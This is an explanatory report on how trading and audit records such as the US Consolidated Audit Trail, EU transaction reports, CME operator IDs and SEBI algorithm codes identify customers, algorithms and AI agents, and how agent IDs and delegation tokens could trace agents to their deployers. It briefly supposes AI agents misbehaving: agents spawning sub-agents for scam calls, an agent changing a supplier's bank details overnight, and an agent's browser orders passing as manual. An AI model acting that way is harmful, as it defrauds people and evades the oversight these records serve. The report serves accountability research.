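The examples involving AI agents are at an earlier stage. Kech points to Agent-Anchor, which he calls a prototype. It gives a company's agents vLEI identities so that a customer can check during a call or chat whether an agent represents the company. It was a runner-up in one category of a GLEIF hackathon that drew more than 110 submissions. A supplier that accepted only vLEI signatures today would probably have to turn away almost all its customers.

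## How does the Consolidated Audit Trail link orders to customers without their names?

Most people who buy shares have neither an LTID nor an LEI, but the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) still covers them. It gives each customer of a US broker one code and adds that code to the customer's orders for shares and listed options, whichever brokers and exchanges handle them. Under changes the SEC approved in 2026, the central database will do this without storing customers' names.

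Regulators wanted such a database because a broker may split an order, combine it with other customers' orders and send the pieces to several exchanges, which may send them on again. Before the CAT, regulators had to piece together records from separate systems, some of them incomplete, inaccurate or slow. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026), which approved the removal of names on 13 January, this made it impractical to follow a customer's order from start to finish. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 had shown how serious the problem was.

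In July 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the stock exchanges and FINRA to create a single audit trail. The SEC approved their plan in November 2016, and brokers began reporting in the summer of 2020. The exchanges and FINRA jointly own CAT LLC, the company that runs the system. Brokers must report most events in the life of an order, such as its receipt, routing or cancellation, by 8 a.m. on the next trading day. The database took in 154 trillion events in 2024.

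From the beginning, the CAT kept customer information apart from trading records. The trading records identified customers only by codes, and a regulator who could search them needed separate approval to open the database of names. The changes since 2020 have gradually emptied that database.

### Who counts as a customer

The CAT plan defines "Customer" to include the account holder and "any person from whom the broker-dealer is authorized to accept trading instructions" for the account. That person could be a spouse, a trustee, an investment adviser or someone with power of attorney. The broker also reports each person's role, so an investigator can distinguish the owner of the money from someone who is only authorized to trade with it.

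This is broader than the large trader rule, which applies to whoever makes the investment decisions. In the large trader example, the adviser's three clients use different brokers. Each client has its own code in the CAT, but the adviser's code should appear on all three accounts, so an investigator could connect them even if the adviser had never registered as a large trader. The Financial Information Forum (FIF), an industry group that works on market data and reporting, argued for this reason that the CAT no longer needed LTIDs. It also asked the SEC to end brokers' duty to tag unidentified large traders.

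FIF's argument depends on brokers reporting advisers correctly. The SEC has anecdotal evidence of errors but lacks the data to tell how common they are. If a broker left an adviser off one account, the adviser would also be missing from the search results, and the investigator might not notice.

Even a complete entry shows only who could have given an instruction. If a couple share an account and their adviser can also trade in it, the account leads to three customers. The SEC found that searches by authorised trader sometimes produced different results from the brokers' own records. It suspects that this is partly due to the design, which allows one code to link to the trading of several authorised people. An investigator who needs to know which person placed an order must ask the broker, who may have a recording of the call or a record of the login. If a computer program chose the order,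 the customer codes would still lead only to the people and organisations linked to the account.

### From one tax number to one code

Suppose a customer, Ana, has accounts at broker A and broker B. Both brokers have her social security number, the nine-digit number that identifies her for tax purposes. Each broker puts the number through a hash function, which turns an input into a string of fixed length. The same input always produces the same string, but no formula recovers the input from the string. The brokers send the resulting string, called the Transformed Identifier (TID), to the CAT instead of the social security number.

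Both brokers use the same function, so Ana's TID is the same at each. The CAT transforms it again to produce her CAT Customer-ID (CCID). If $H$ is the brokers' function and $G$ is the CAT's, then

$$\text{CCID} = G\big(H(\text{tax number})\big)$$

The CAT does not send the CCID back to the brokers. It keeps a table that matches TIDs to CCIDs, so that Ana gets the same CCID when another broker reports her. FIF asked whether the CAT could delete each TID after use, to protect customers' tax numbers. CAT LLC replied that without the table it could not check whether a TID already had a CCID. Every report would then produce a new CCID, even when the same broker reported the same account twice.

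Each broker also makes up a Firm Designated ID (FDID) for each account and includes it in its order reports. The FDID is not the account number, which brokers no longer send. Here are Ana's codes, invented and shortened:

| | Broker A | Broker B |
|---|---|---|
| Tax number on file | Ana's | Ana's |
| TID sent to the CAT | 7c41e9 | 7c41e9 |
| CCID created by the CAT | 88205 | 88205 |
| FDID for the account | A-5501 | QX-77 |

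One morning Ana buys shares through one broker and sells the same number through the other. The brokers report:

| Time | Broker | FDID | Order | CCID added by the CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | A | A-5501 | Buy 5,000 at $8 | 88205 |
| 10:02:12 | B | QX-77 | Sell 5,000 at $8 | 88205 |

When the reports arrive, the CAT checks that each FDID exists and was active on the date of the trade. It then looks up the customer behind the FDID and adds the CCID. Broker A knows only that Ana bought shares, and broker B knows only that she sold them. The exchange's records show two brokers trading with each other, while the CAT's records show the same customer on both sides of the trade.

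### From a suspicious pattern to a name

Someone who trades with herself can make a share look more actively traded than it is, which may attract other buyers. US law prohibits such trades when the purpose is to mislead. Suppose an exchange's monitoring software detects Ana's pattern of trading with herself every morning. The investigator knows that customer 88205 is responsible, but not who that is, because the CCID is a pseudonym.

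The investigator looks up 88205 and finds two FDIDs, A-5501 from broker A and QX-77 from broker B. She sends one of the brokers its own FDID and asks for the customer's name and address. The broker replies that the account belongs to Ana. According to the SEC, asking one broker is enough, because the others should give the same answer. Asking both may still be useful, because if broker A named Ana and broker B named someone else, the investigator would know that the CCID was wrong.

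The New York Stock Exchange and its sister exchanges told the SEC that they had gone back to blue-sheet requests for customer information after the exemption of February 2025. They already use CCIDs to find which brokers to ask, and they give each broker its own identifier for the customer's account so that it knows which customer they mean. Without CCIDs, they would have to ask more brokers, and the brokers would have more work.

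The reverse search, from a person to her orders, is harder. Suppose a former colleague tells the SEC that Ana has been trading on inside information, but doesn't know which brokers she uses. When the CAT held names, an investigator could search for hers and find her CCID and all her orders. Without names, the investigator needs an identifier from elsewhere. The March 2026 changes require CAT LLC to provide a tool that turns a social security number, a company's tax number or certain foreign identifiers into a CCID. An investigator who has only Ana's name may have to ask many brokers whether Ana is a customer. The SEC calls this a "scattershot" request and accepts that regulators might consider it impractical.

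### What the SEC removed

The original plan required brokers to report each customer's name, address, date of birth and tax number. The SEC has cut the list in four steps:

| Date | What brokers no longer have to report |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Individuals' tax numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers |
| February 2025 | Names, addresses and birth years of individuals with US tax numbers |
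| 13 January 2026 | Names, addresses and birth years of all other customers, and organisations' tax numbers |
| 27 March 2026 | LTIDs and LEIs |

The February 2025 step was optional, and many brokers kept sending names, partly because changing their systems would cost money. By September 2025, about 12% of customer records contained the dummy values that CAT LLC's contractor had suggested in place of real names, addresses and birth years. The other records became less reliable, because brokers no longer had to correct them and a regulator could not tell a current address from an old one.

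In January 2026 the SEC ended the reporting of these details and ordered CAT LLC to delete the stored data or make it inaccessible to regulators. It also extended the change to foreign individuals and to organisations, which accounted for about 89% of the dollar value of share trading in the second quarter of 2025. Brokers still use an organisation's tax number to create its TID, but they no longer send the number itself, because a broker might mistakenly enter an individual's social security number, which also has nine digits, in that field.

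At that stage the SEC kept LTIDs and LEIs because they could help regulators identify organisations without names. It reversed this decision ten weeks later. In its March order, published on 1 April (Federal Register, 2026), the SEC reasoned that regulators can still follow an organisation's trading because every customer will have a CCID, and that brokers will have less to report.

A CCID does not identify the organisation, however, so an investigator who has only a CCID must ask a broker instead of looking up an LEI in the public register. CAT LLC counted 4,243,672 US organisations in the database, of which only 37,627, or fewer than 1%, had an LEI. Among 143,793 foreign organisations, about 25% had one. Removing the LEI therefore made no difference for most organisations. The loss could still be significant if the organisations with LEIs were also the heaviest traders, but the count does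 not include trading volumes.

### What remains, and from when

The March order replaces the customer database with a smaller one, the Reference Database. Brokers will report the following:

| Use | Data |
|---|---|
| Creating the CCID | The TID and the type of number behind it; for foreign customers, also the kind of identifier and the country that issued it |
| Adding the CCID to orders | The FDID, the dates on which the account opened and closed, and the dates on which each customer's role in it began and ended |
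| Describing the account | Customer type, account type, the individual's role in the account, clearing broker, branch office and registered representative |

A clearing broker settles trades, often for another broker. A registered representative is the broker's licensed employee who deals with the customer. The record can still lead to this employee, though not directly to the customer, so an investigator who wants to know who called on a particular morning could start with the representative.

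The dates are useful because people's roles change. If Ana gave her brother authority to trade in March and withdrew it in June, an investigator looking at an order from May can see that two people could have placed it, whereas a list of current roles would show only Ana. The wording that CAT LLC (2026) proposed in February, which the SEC largely adopted, also requires that regulators be able to obtain historical changes to these data easily.

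Many brokers had never collected tax numbers from people who could trade in an account but did not own it, so they could not create TIDs for these authorised traders. Brokers could temporarily report them to the CAT by name alone, but the January order includes those names among the data to delete. An authorised trader may therefore have neither a name nor a code in the central record, unless the broker has since collected a tax number.

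The plan as the SEC amended it in March 2026 should govern by December 2026, unless the SEC changes it again first. It no longer requires brokers to report names, addresses, birth years, tax numbers, LTIDs or LEIs. CAT LLC's contractor estimated that introducing the new database would take nine to twelve months, including three to four months of testing. If the work began with the order, it would finish between late December 2026 and late March 2027, so some of the old data could still be in the system in December.

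The January order had a slower timetable for deletion. Regulators would no longer be able to see the names after about three months, and the CAT would later reject any report that contained them. CAT LLC would erase the old data about nine to twelve months after moving the rest to the new database. CAT LLC said this timetable could change, and the SEC encouraged it to give regulators more time. The March changes largely replace that project, and CAT LLC expects shutting down the whole customer database to be simpler than altering it. The SEC's plan to rescind Rule 613 could supersede both timetables.

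### When one person has two codes

The system works only if each customer has exactly one CCID. The SEC says errors are probably rare among US individuals and organisations, because its staff do not routinely find them. This is fairly weak evidence, since some errors are hard to find.

Suppose a clerk at broker B swaps two digits of Ana's social security number. The resulting TID is wrong, but it will pass the CAT's checks if it matches another valid number. Ana now has one CCID at broker A and another at broker B, so the investigator no longer sees the same customer on both sides of the trade. If the wrong number belongs to Ben, who also has a brokerage account, Ana's orders at broker B will appear under Ben's CCID, and the investigator might ask Ben to explain them.

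Names helped regulators catch such mistakes. A search for Ana's name and birth year might have revealed two CCIDs, and a search for Ben's CCID might have returned two names. The SEC acknowledges that investigators will now find some errors later or not at all. Searching the whole database for wrong codes would be extremely expensive and could still miss some.

Foreign customers pose a greater problem because one person can have several CCIDs. A French investor might open one account with her passport and another with a US permanent resident number. Each document produces a different TID, and so a different CCID. The new fields for document type and issuing country should help distinguish two people whose passports have the same number, but they do not link two documents that belong to one person. CAT LLC instructs brokers on which document to use, but only when a customer has several valid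 documents at the same firm. An investigator who suspects that a customer has a second CCID has to ask more brokers.

This weakness matters most when the customer is trying to avoid detection. Ana has one social security number and cannot easily get another, but someone with two passports can present a different one to each broker, and neither broker would have reason to object. A dishonest customer could also trade through a relative's account or a shell company, and the CAT would correctly give the relative or the company a separate CCID.

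### The dispute over names

The main argument for removing names is that a central database of investors would attract thieves. A criminal who knew a customer's name, address and birth year could try to impersonate the customer to a broker, or the broker to the customer. The SEC decided that this risk had grown since 2012 and that stronger encryption would cost a lot without eliminating it.

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the 2025 exemption "a mistake" and opposed making it permanent. It argued that criminals could steal the same details from banks, card companies and brokers. The SEC replied that the exchanges could not control those risks but could control what the CAT stored. Removing the details from the CAT still leaves one fewer database to steal them from, and a break-in at a single broker would not expose the customers of all the others.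 Moving identification back to blue sheets also creates some risk. FIF complained that blue-sheet files include social security numbers in readable form, so each additional request may send out the kind of data that the CAT no longer accepts.

The TIDs also offer less protection than they appear to. A social security number has nine digits, so there are only a billion possible values. FIF pointed out that an attacker could hash every one and compare the results with stolen TIDs, which is known as a rainbow table attack. In describing the error checks, the SEC itself says that CAT LLC's contractor can "trivially" work out the TIDs for all valid social security numbers. An attacker who knew the function could do the same.

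In January the SEC answered that the TIDs were in an isolated part of the system, which only a few approved staff could enter temporarily to fix problems. The protection therefore comes from restricting access, not from the hash. The March changes delete the plan's definition of that isolated part and place TIDs in the Reference Database. They also give regulators a table of FDIDs, CCIDs and "Reference Data", a term that includes the TID. According to the March order, the process for creating CCIDs is materially the same, so the isolation may well continue in practice, but the plan no longer guarantees it as clearly.

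The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), which represents brokers and banks, supported removing names but warned that CCIDs still pose a privacy risk. Once a regulator learns who is behind a CCID, it can in theory follow that person's trading indefinitely, including trades unrelated to the original inquiry. The New York exchanges replied that a CCID poses no privacy risk because it contains no personal information. That is true of the code on its own, but SIFMA is right about the risk once someone has linked the code to a person. A lasting pseudonymous code for an AI agent would carry the same risk. The SEC relies on access rules and logs to prevent misuse. It could not easily issue a new code for each inquiry, because a regulator needs a stable code to follow a customer from one broker to another.

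Cost was also a reason to remove names. In 2016 the SEC expected the central database to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The original 2025 budget was about $249 million, which CAT LLC later reduced to $188 million. CAT LLC estimated that removing names would save $7 million to $9 million a year, or 4% to 5% of the reduced budget, after one-off costs of $4.5 million to $5.5 million. Some of the expense will move to brokers, who must answer more requests. CAT LLC expects the savings to outweigh those costs, though it could not say how much brokers would spend changing their own systems.

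CAT LLC also considered abolishing the CCID, the code that connects one customer's orders, which would have saved $6.5 million to $9 million a year in cloud costs. According to the Federal Register, FIF objected that this would remove a core function of the CAT to save less than 3% of the CAT's cost. Brokers would also have faced many more blue-sheet requests. Their industry groups had strong reasons to want customers' names out of the database, but they wanted to keep the CCID.

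### How long it takes to get a name

SIFMA supported the March changes too, but said they left open "how regulators plan to identify a person engaged in problematic trading activity". It asked the exchanges, or at least FINRA, to work with brokers on a new system in which a regulator could send an FDID and receive the customer's details securely. The system could eventually replace blue sheets.

The SEC answered that regulators would have enough information to investigate, because every customer has a CCID and the table connects it to the brokers' FDIDs. It considered a new request system outside the scope of the March decision, although in January it had encouraged the exchanges to build one. CAT LLC replied in the Federal Register that some exchanges were studying possible solutions. The SEC's answer explains how an investigator can identify which broker to ask, but not how the broker would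 reply, which was SIFMA's question. For now, brokers still reply through the blue-sheet system.

There is little evidence on how much time it adds to get a customer's name from a broker instead of looking it up in the CAT. CAT LLC told the SEC that the delay would rarely matter and would not materially impede investigations. SEC staff had found that asking the broker could take materially longer but generally did not delay their work. Neither gave an average or maximum time. The best available guide is the usual deadline of ten business days for ordinary blue-sheet requests.

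Under the March changes, investigators would have fully linked trading data for Ana's trade by the morning of the sixth day after it. If they then asked broker A for her name and the broker took the full ten business days to answer, they would have it about three weeks after the trade. The SEC can shorten the wait for linked data, but not the broker's response time, by asking for provisional links. If it asks early enough, these should normally be ready by the evening of the second day.

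For many investigations, three weeks is probably acceptable. Even when the CAT held names, investigators often had to contact brokers, for instance to check that the data were complete or to learn about activity that brokers do not report to the CAT. But they could close some cases using the central records alone, and in some of those they will now need to contact a broker. The SEC also expects that regulators may abandon or change some of their work because the extra requests would take too much effort.

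Delay is more serious when the trading is still going on or the money is about to leave the country. The SEC admits that losing the names of foreign customers could slow its efforts to take "swift and covert actions". Regulators could look up a name in the CAT without alerting anyone outside, but now they have to ask at least one broker, which reveals their interest in the customer. If the customer has several CCIDs, the investigator may have to alert several brokers before she learns whose trading it is.

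## How do trading records identify an algorithm and the person behind it?

An investigator can use the US Consolidated Audit Trail to find the people and organisations linked to an account, or the broker's employee who serves them, but it does not identify software that chose an order. Some other trading records go further. In the European Union, investment firms report one code for the person or algorithm that decided on a trade and another for the one that executed it. The US exchange operator CME Group collects a code for whoever is watching the software, and Indian exchanges issue codes to algorithms. FINRA registers the people who design algorithms but does not put their names on orders.

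### Separate codes for deciding and executing

EU investment firms must report their trades to a national regulator under the Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation (MiFIR). The detailed rules are in Delegated Regulation 2017/590, usually called *RTS 22* (2016). Each report has one field for the investment decision and another for execution, and the firm enters in each the code of a person or an algorithm.

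*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), a companion regulation on algorithmic trading, distinguishes investment decision algorithms, which determine which security to buy or sell, from execution algorithms, which carry out that decision, for example by choosing the exchange, timing and size of each order. According to *RTS 22*, regulators need to know about execution because whoever chooses the exchange or other conditions of an order can also be responsible for market abuse. An execution algorithm could mislead other traders about demand by placing and cancelling a stream of orders, even if it doesn't choose what to buy.

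Suppose that Marie Durand, a French citizen born on 4 May 1985, manages a pension fund's portfolio at an investment firm. The fund has left the choice of investments to the firm. Durand decides to buy 50,000 shares, and a program that the firm calls SPLIT-03 divides the purchase into small orders and spreads them over three exchanges. On another day a different program, TREND-12, both picks the shares and buys them. The main identifiers in the firm's reports would be:

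| | Durand decides, SPLIT-03 executes | TREND-12 does both |
|---|---|---|
| Investment firm | The firm's LEI | The firm's LEI |
| Client | The pension fund's LEI | The pension fund's LEI |
| Investment decision (field 57) | FR19850504MARIEDURAN | TREND-12 |
| Execution (field 59) | SPLIT-03 | TREND-12 |

Durand's code combines her country, her date of birth and the first five letters of each name. The European Securities and Markets Authority's guidelines, *Transaction reporting, order record keeping and clock synchronisation under MiFID II* (2016), cover how to build such codes. Some countries use a national identity number instead. Either way, the code should stay the same if she changes employer, so a regulator could follow her decisions from one firm to the next. The firm made up the codes for its two programs, so a regulator has to ask the firm what they stand for.

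A regulator looking into the first purchase can ask Durand why she made it. The second report identifies no individual, because the client and the firm are organisations and TREND-12 is a program. The regulator therefore has to find the person through the firm's internal register, which must show who was responsible for TREND-12 on the day of the trade.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* requires firms to record each material change to their trading software, including when it was made, who made it and who approved it. A regulator should so be able to find out who last changed the algorithm TREND-12 before the trade. But a programmer who changed it in March may have had no part in running it in May.

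### Choosing one person when several decided

Each field holds one code, so a firm has to choose one person when several took part. *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, reproduces Article 8 of the regulation, which the UK kept after leaving the EU. Under Article 8, the firm must report the person with "primary responsibility" for the decision, using criteria it set beforehand.

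Suppose Durand and two colleagues vote on each purchase, and the firm's criterion gives primary responsibility to the portfolio's manager. Durand's code will appear in the trading record even when the other two outvoted her. Setting the criteria in advance makes it harder for the firm to pick a scapegoat once a regulator starts asking questions. But the firm writes the criteria itself, and the regulator will learn about the two colleagues only from the firm's records.

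Article 9 applies the same test to execution, where the choice may also be between a person and an algorithm. If a trader starts SPLIT-03, sets its pace and pauses it at noon, one firm might name the trader under its criteria and another might name the program, so regulators could receive different codes for the same conduct. A firm that didn't want to expose its traders could probably write criteria that let it name the program nearly every time.

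Article 8 has no equivalent test for an investment decision that a person and an algorithm make together. AI agents are likely to be used this way. For example, an agent might propose a trade for an employee to approve with one click. The regulator can't tell that an agent was involved if the firm reports the employee, or who approved the trade if it reports the agent.

The decision field also covers only decisions made inside the firm, either for its own account or for a client who has given it discretion. A customer who lets an AI agent send orders to a broker has made the decision outside the broker's firm. The broker therefore leaves the field blank, so it can't be used to identify the agent.

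### What counts as the same algorithm

Under Article 8, a firm's code for an algorithm must be unique to the "set of code or trading strategy" that makes up the algorithm, regardless of what the algorithm trades or where. The firm must use the code consistently once it has assigned it to an algorithm or a version of one, and the code must be unique over time. An algorithm coded TREND-12 therefore keeps that code whether it trades in Paris or Frankfurt, and the firm cannot give the code to a new program after retiring the old one. Another firm may also use the code TREND-12, but the LEI in every report shows which firm's algorithm it is.

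The conditions don't define how much an algorithm can change before it needs a new code. A firm may give every version its own code, but the wording doesn't clearly require this. A regulator would also find it hard to spot a wrong code without the firm's help, because only the firm assigns the codes.

Article 8 has not changed since it took effect on 3 January 2018, according to the legal database Better Regulation. The EU revised MiFIR in March 2024, and parts of that revision depend on changes to the reporting standard. ESMA consulted on such changes but decided in June 2025 not to propose any. It wanted a wider review of overlapping reporting rules first, according to RegAlert's *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting* (2025).

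That review led to ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach*, published on 2 July 2026. ESMA wants national regulators to give low priority to enforcing several optional fields, such as the short-selling indicator, but its list does not include the decision field or the execution field. It also recommends replacing three sets of reporting rules with a single system, which would start in the second half of 2031 at the earliest, according to Linklaters' *ESMA's final report proposes annual net cost savings*. ESMA has not yet decided which data the new templates will include, so the two fields could still change.

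### The person watching the algorithm

CME Group, which runs several large US futures exchanges, identifies people rather than programs. Its Rule 576 requires an operator ID on every order that reaches Globex, its electronic trading platform. Traders often call this code "Tag 50" after the message field that holds it. Clearing members, the firms that settle trades for themselves and their customers, must ensure that each ID is unique among those they handle. Under *CME Globex Operator ID Requirements* (2020), they must generally tell the exchange who is behind an ID "immediately upon request" and keep the relevant records for at least five years. Other traders cannot see the ID.

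An operator ID can stand for one person who is solely responsible for an automated system and actively monitors it. It can also stand for a team, but only if the members run the system at the same time. Each team has a head trader, and where CME Group requires registration, the register lists every member and their role. A new shift needs a new ID if the people change. Suppose that TREND-12 also traded US futures for most of the day:

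| Time | What happened | Operator ID |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00–16:00 | Lena monitored the program alone | LENA01 |
| 16:00–24:00 | Omar, as head trader, and Priya monitored it together | TEAM-B |
| 18:20 | Priya cancelled an order by hand | PRIYA01 |

Priya has to use her own ID at 18:20 because a team ID may be used only for automated messages. If Lena had cancelled an order by hand, she could have used the same ID as for the program's orders, with a separate marker showing that the message was manual. A colleague who started TREND-12 in the morning and then left would not appear in the table. A senior manager could not be head trader on every shift just because she is financially responsible for the program and oversees decisions about it.

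Under a similar rule, the invented payment system would have recorded a second code beside "run-4417" to identify whoever was on duty at 02:14. A firm that left an AI agent running overnight with nobody watching couldn't truthfully fill in that code. CME Group does allow one person to cover a longer period than a normal shift, provided they can show an effective way to monitor the system throughout.

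The operator ID doesn't show which algorithm placed an order. CME Group lets one person run any number of automated systems, as long as that person can monitor them effectively. If Lena was running TREND-12 alongside three other programs, an investigator would have to ask her or her firm which one placed the order.

Other exchanges may be less strict about shifts. Trading Technologies' *CFE ATS Operator ID FAQ* says that on Cboe's futures exchange, one ID may be enough for a team that monitors a coordinated strategy across several shifts. An investigator would then also need the team's work schedule.

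CME Group checks for misuse of these codes, including missing or inaccurate registrations, IDs whose operators it cannot identify, and manual orders with the wrong marker. Waitz, of Eventus, reports that US futures exchanges have imposed fines of up to $500,000 for operator ID violations. Eventus sells surveillance software, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but the rules Waitz describes address the same problem that shared logins create.

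### The people who design the algorithm

The person watching a trading program may not know why it made a particular trade, but the people responsible for its strategy should. Since January 2017, FINRA has required brokers' staff to pass an exam and register as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for trading shares. The same requirement applies to staff who supervise or direct that work from day to day.

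FINRA's 2016 guidance gives an example of the rule in which a head trader describes the strategy he wants, a lead developer builds it and a junior developer helps write the code. The head trader and the lead developer must both register, because one is primarily responsible for the design and the other for the development, but the junior developer does not have to. Under FINRA's rule, two people can therefore have primary responsibility for different parts of one algorithm, whereas an EU firm can enter only one code for each decision.

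The registration does not connect either person to an order. An investigator with a suspicious trade must first ask the broker which algorithm produced it and who designed that algorithm. The investigator can then check the register to confirm that the people the broker names had the right qualification. The register alone cannot identify the designers, because staff who place orders by hand also register as securities traders.

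### Codes from the exchange in India

In India, the exchange rather than the firm issues the algorithm's identifier. *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), sets the rules for retail investors who trade through a broker's application programming interface (API), which lets software send orders directly. The broker must get the exchange's permission for each algorithm, put the exchange's identifier on its orders and seek approval for any later change. The exchange can use the identifier to stop one algorithm's orders without stopping everyone else's.

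Many investors use algorithms written by outside providers. SEBI does not regulate these providers, but they must be on an exchange's approved list. The broker is legally the principal and the provider is its agent, and the broker alone must handle investors' complaints about algorithmic trading. An investigator can therefore use an identifier to find a registered algorithm and a broker that has to respond.

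Investors who write their own programs must register them only if they exceed 10 orders per second on an exchange, according to Finsec Law Advisors. Orders from slower programs still need a tag, because *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025), from the National Stock Exchange of India, treats every order that a customer sends through an API as algorithmic. The broker Angel One explains that orders from these slower programs carry a generic identifier, which shows that software placed the order but not which software. Investigators depend on the broker to trace the customer. The broker must issue a separate API key to each customer and accept orders only from an internet address it has approved.

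NSE orders also include a 13-digit code for the channel they came through. NSE's *Corrigendum to "Safer participation of Retail investors in Algorithmic trading"* (2025) assigns twelve 4s to orders from a customer's API connection, followed by 0, 2 or 4 to mark the type of algorithmic order. For orders that customers enter by hand on a broker's website, the code begins with twelve 1s, and the last digit must mark them as non-algorithmic. NSE automatically rejects some invalid digits, but this checks only the code's format. If an AI agent used the broker's website through a browser as a person would, its orders would presumably pass as manual.

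The framework took more than a year to come into force. SEBI first planned to start in August 2025 and then moved the date to October. Most brokers still needed more time to change their systems, so SEBI (2025) set a series of deadlines, including a test session by 3 January 2026. From 5 January, brokers that missed these deadlines could not accept new retail customers for API trading. The framework would apply to all brokers from 1 April 2026.

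### When the behaviour changes but the code does not

All these arrangements assume that an algorithm is fairly stable. An AI agent based on a large language model is less stable. Its trades depend on the model, the tools it can use, the information it reads and the prompt (its written instructions). A firm can rewrite the prompt without changing the program that runs the agent.

Suppose that Durand's firm replaces TREND-12 with an agent that it reports as AGENT-7. On Monday the prompt tells the agent to hold shares when a company announces its profits. On Tuesday a manager adds a sentence telling it to sell beforehand. The software is identical on both days, but the agent now sells where it would have held. The rules respond differently to such a change:

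| Arrangement | What a change to the algorithm requires |
|---|---|
| EU transaction report | A new code if the firm considers it a new algorithm, and perhaps for a new version |
| CME operator ID | Nothing, unless the people monitoring it also change |
| FINRA registration | Registration of whoever is primarily responsible for a significant change |
| SEBI framework | Approval from the exchange, and a new registration if the logic of a "black box" algorithm changes |

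Under the EU rule, the firm could argue that AGENT-7 is still the same set of code. A regulator could reply that the prompt is the trading strategy, written in ordinary language, so Tuesday's agent needs a new identifier. The rule's text supports both readings. If the firm keeps the old identifier, one algorithm will appear in the reports to have traded in two opposite ways, with no explanation.

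SEBI has the strictest rule for changes that a provider makes deliberately. It defines a black box algorithm as one whose logic the user does not know and cannot replicate, which would fit most language-model agents sold to investors. The provider must register as a research analyst, keep a detailed research report on each such algorithm and register the algorithm again if its logic changes. If every edit to a prompt counted as a change of logic, a provider that edited its prompts daily would need a new registration every day, and exchanges would soon have to decide which edits require registration.

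An agent that an investor builds at home would probably avoid registration. A language model usually takes seconds to plan a step, so such an agent would rarely send more than 10 orders per second. It would carry the same generic identifier as other people's slow programs, before and after any change. NSE separately requires brokers to report whether they use AI and machine-learning systems, but these periodic filings do not show which orders came from those systems.

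An agent's behavior can change without anyone at the firm changing it. The model's supplier may update the model while the firm's software and prompt stay the same, so the exact model version needs its own identifier. The agent might also read a misleading news story and start selling. In that case there is no new version to record, and nobody has modified the algorithm in FINRA's or SEBI's sense.

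CME Group's approach works best here, because Lena is the right person to ask about her shift whatever has happened to the agent. But if the manager edited the prompt overnight, Lena may be as puzzled by Tuesday's trades as the investigator is. The EU's required record of material software changes would lead to the manager only if the firm treated the edit as a material change. The firm could easily consider a single added sentence too minor to record, even though it reversed the agent's trades.

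## How could an agent's log entry be tied to the firm that deployed it?

Trading records lead to a firm because orders pass through a registered broker or investment firm. An AI agent can send a request to almost any website without such an intermediary. In the invented case, suppose that a wholesaler called Alder runs the agent, and that the agent changed bank details on the supplier's portal. The portal accepts changes from any software that supplies a valid invoice number, so Alder did not need an account there. The supplier's log shows:

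`02:14 | 203.0.113.9 | run-4417 | bank details | changed`

The number after the time is a network address, which may belong to a cloud provider with thousands of customers. The entry needs another identifier before it can be traced to Alder. This could be an ID for the agent instance, a token that records who delegated the task, a mandate signed under the firm's vLEI, or a pseudonymous code from a registry.

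### An ID for each agent instance

In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed that companies running AI systems give each instance an ID and send it with every request to an outside service. The ID would contain an identifier made up of a code for the system and a code for the instance, so the supplier's entry might then include "assistant-3:9f27". The ID would also contain or link to information about the agent, starting with a description of the system, a database of its past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

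Those last links matter because an agent can create sub-agents. In one example from Chan and colleagues, a user tells an agent to make scam calls, and the agent creates sub-agents to help, perhaps at several AI companies. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID with the call, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could try to trace the calls through internet addresses instead, so the IDs might only save time. An ID would also help a website report a malfunctioning agent to the company that can shut it down. Without one, the website can block the agent but can't stop it from moving on to other sites.

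The ID may not lead directly to Alder. Chan and colleagues use "deployer" to mean a company that runs AI systems for users, such as OpenAI or Microsoft. If Alder rents its agent from one of these companies, the supplier can trace the request to the AI company, which must then look up its customer. If Alder runs the agent on its own computers, there is no AI company to issue the ID. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service for such users, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. They leave the details to later work.

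Providing an ID would be extra work for Alder, while the supplier would get most of the benefit. Chan and colleagues therefore consider how others could push firms to provide IDs. Governments could require banks to collect IDs from AI systems that carry out large transactions, and websites could limit requests from agents without IDs. They point to HTTPS, the encrypted web connection, which became the norm without central enforcement, partly because browsers warned users about sites that lacked it. But most people use one of a few browsers, whereas agents use many kinds of software, and anyone can write an interface that doesn't ask for an ID. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited trials, in which agents without IDs can still use services.

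Software companies have since built agent identities for use inside firms. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which gives each agent an identity and logs the agent's actions under that identity. Every agent must have a sponsor, a person or group accountable for its purpose and for decisions such as when to retire it. A competing product from WSO2 also logs agents' actions separately from people's, but it does not connect an agent's permissions to a legal document. These products would help Alder trace "run-4417" in its own log but wouldn't help the supplier find Alder, because Microsoft's software stores the sponsor's name in the deploying firm's own directory.

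### Tokens that record who is acting for whom

When someone allows a calendar app to read her email, the email service usually gives the app an access token to use in place of her password. Many services do this with a standard called OAuth 2.0. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, added a procedure called token exchange in RFC 8693. Software presents a token it already has and receives a new one, for example to use at another service. The new token can have a subject field naming the party whose authority is being used and an actor field naming the party using that authority.

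If Alder's login server issued such a token and the portal accepted it, the supplier could record:

`issuer: login.alder.example | subject: Alder payments | actor: run-4417`

Now suppose that run-4417 passes the job to another agent, run-4418, which exchanges the token for a new one. The new token can list run-4418 as the current actor and keep run-4417 in a nested field as the previous one:

`subject: Alder payments | actor: run-4418 (previous actor: run-4417)`

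Each further hand-over can add another layer, so the supplier could see the whole delegation chain. The standard does not guarantee this, because it also allows a token that contains only the subject, which would make the agent look like Alder's payments team. If run-4417 gives its own token to run-4418, the log will attribute run-4418's actions to run-4417. The token also identifies a web domain rather than a registered company. The supplier's portal must already trust Alder's login server, so these tokens are most useful between firms that already do business together.

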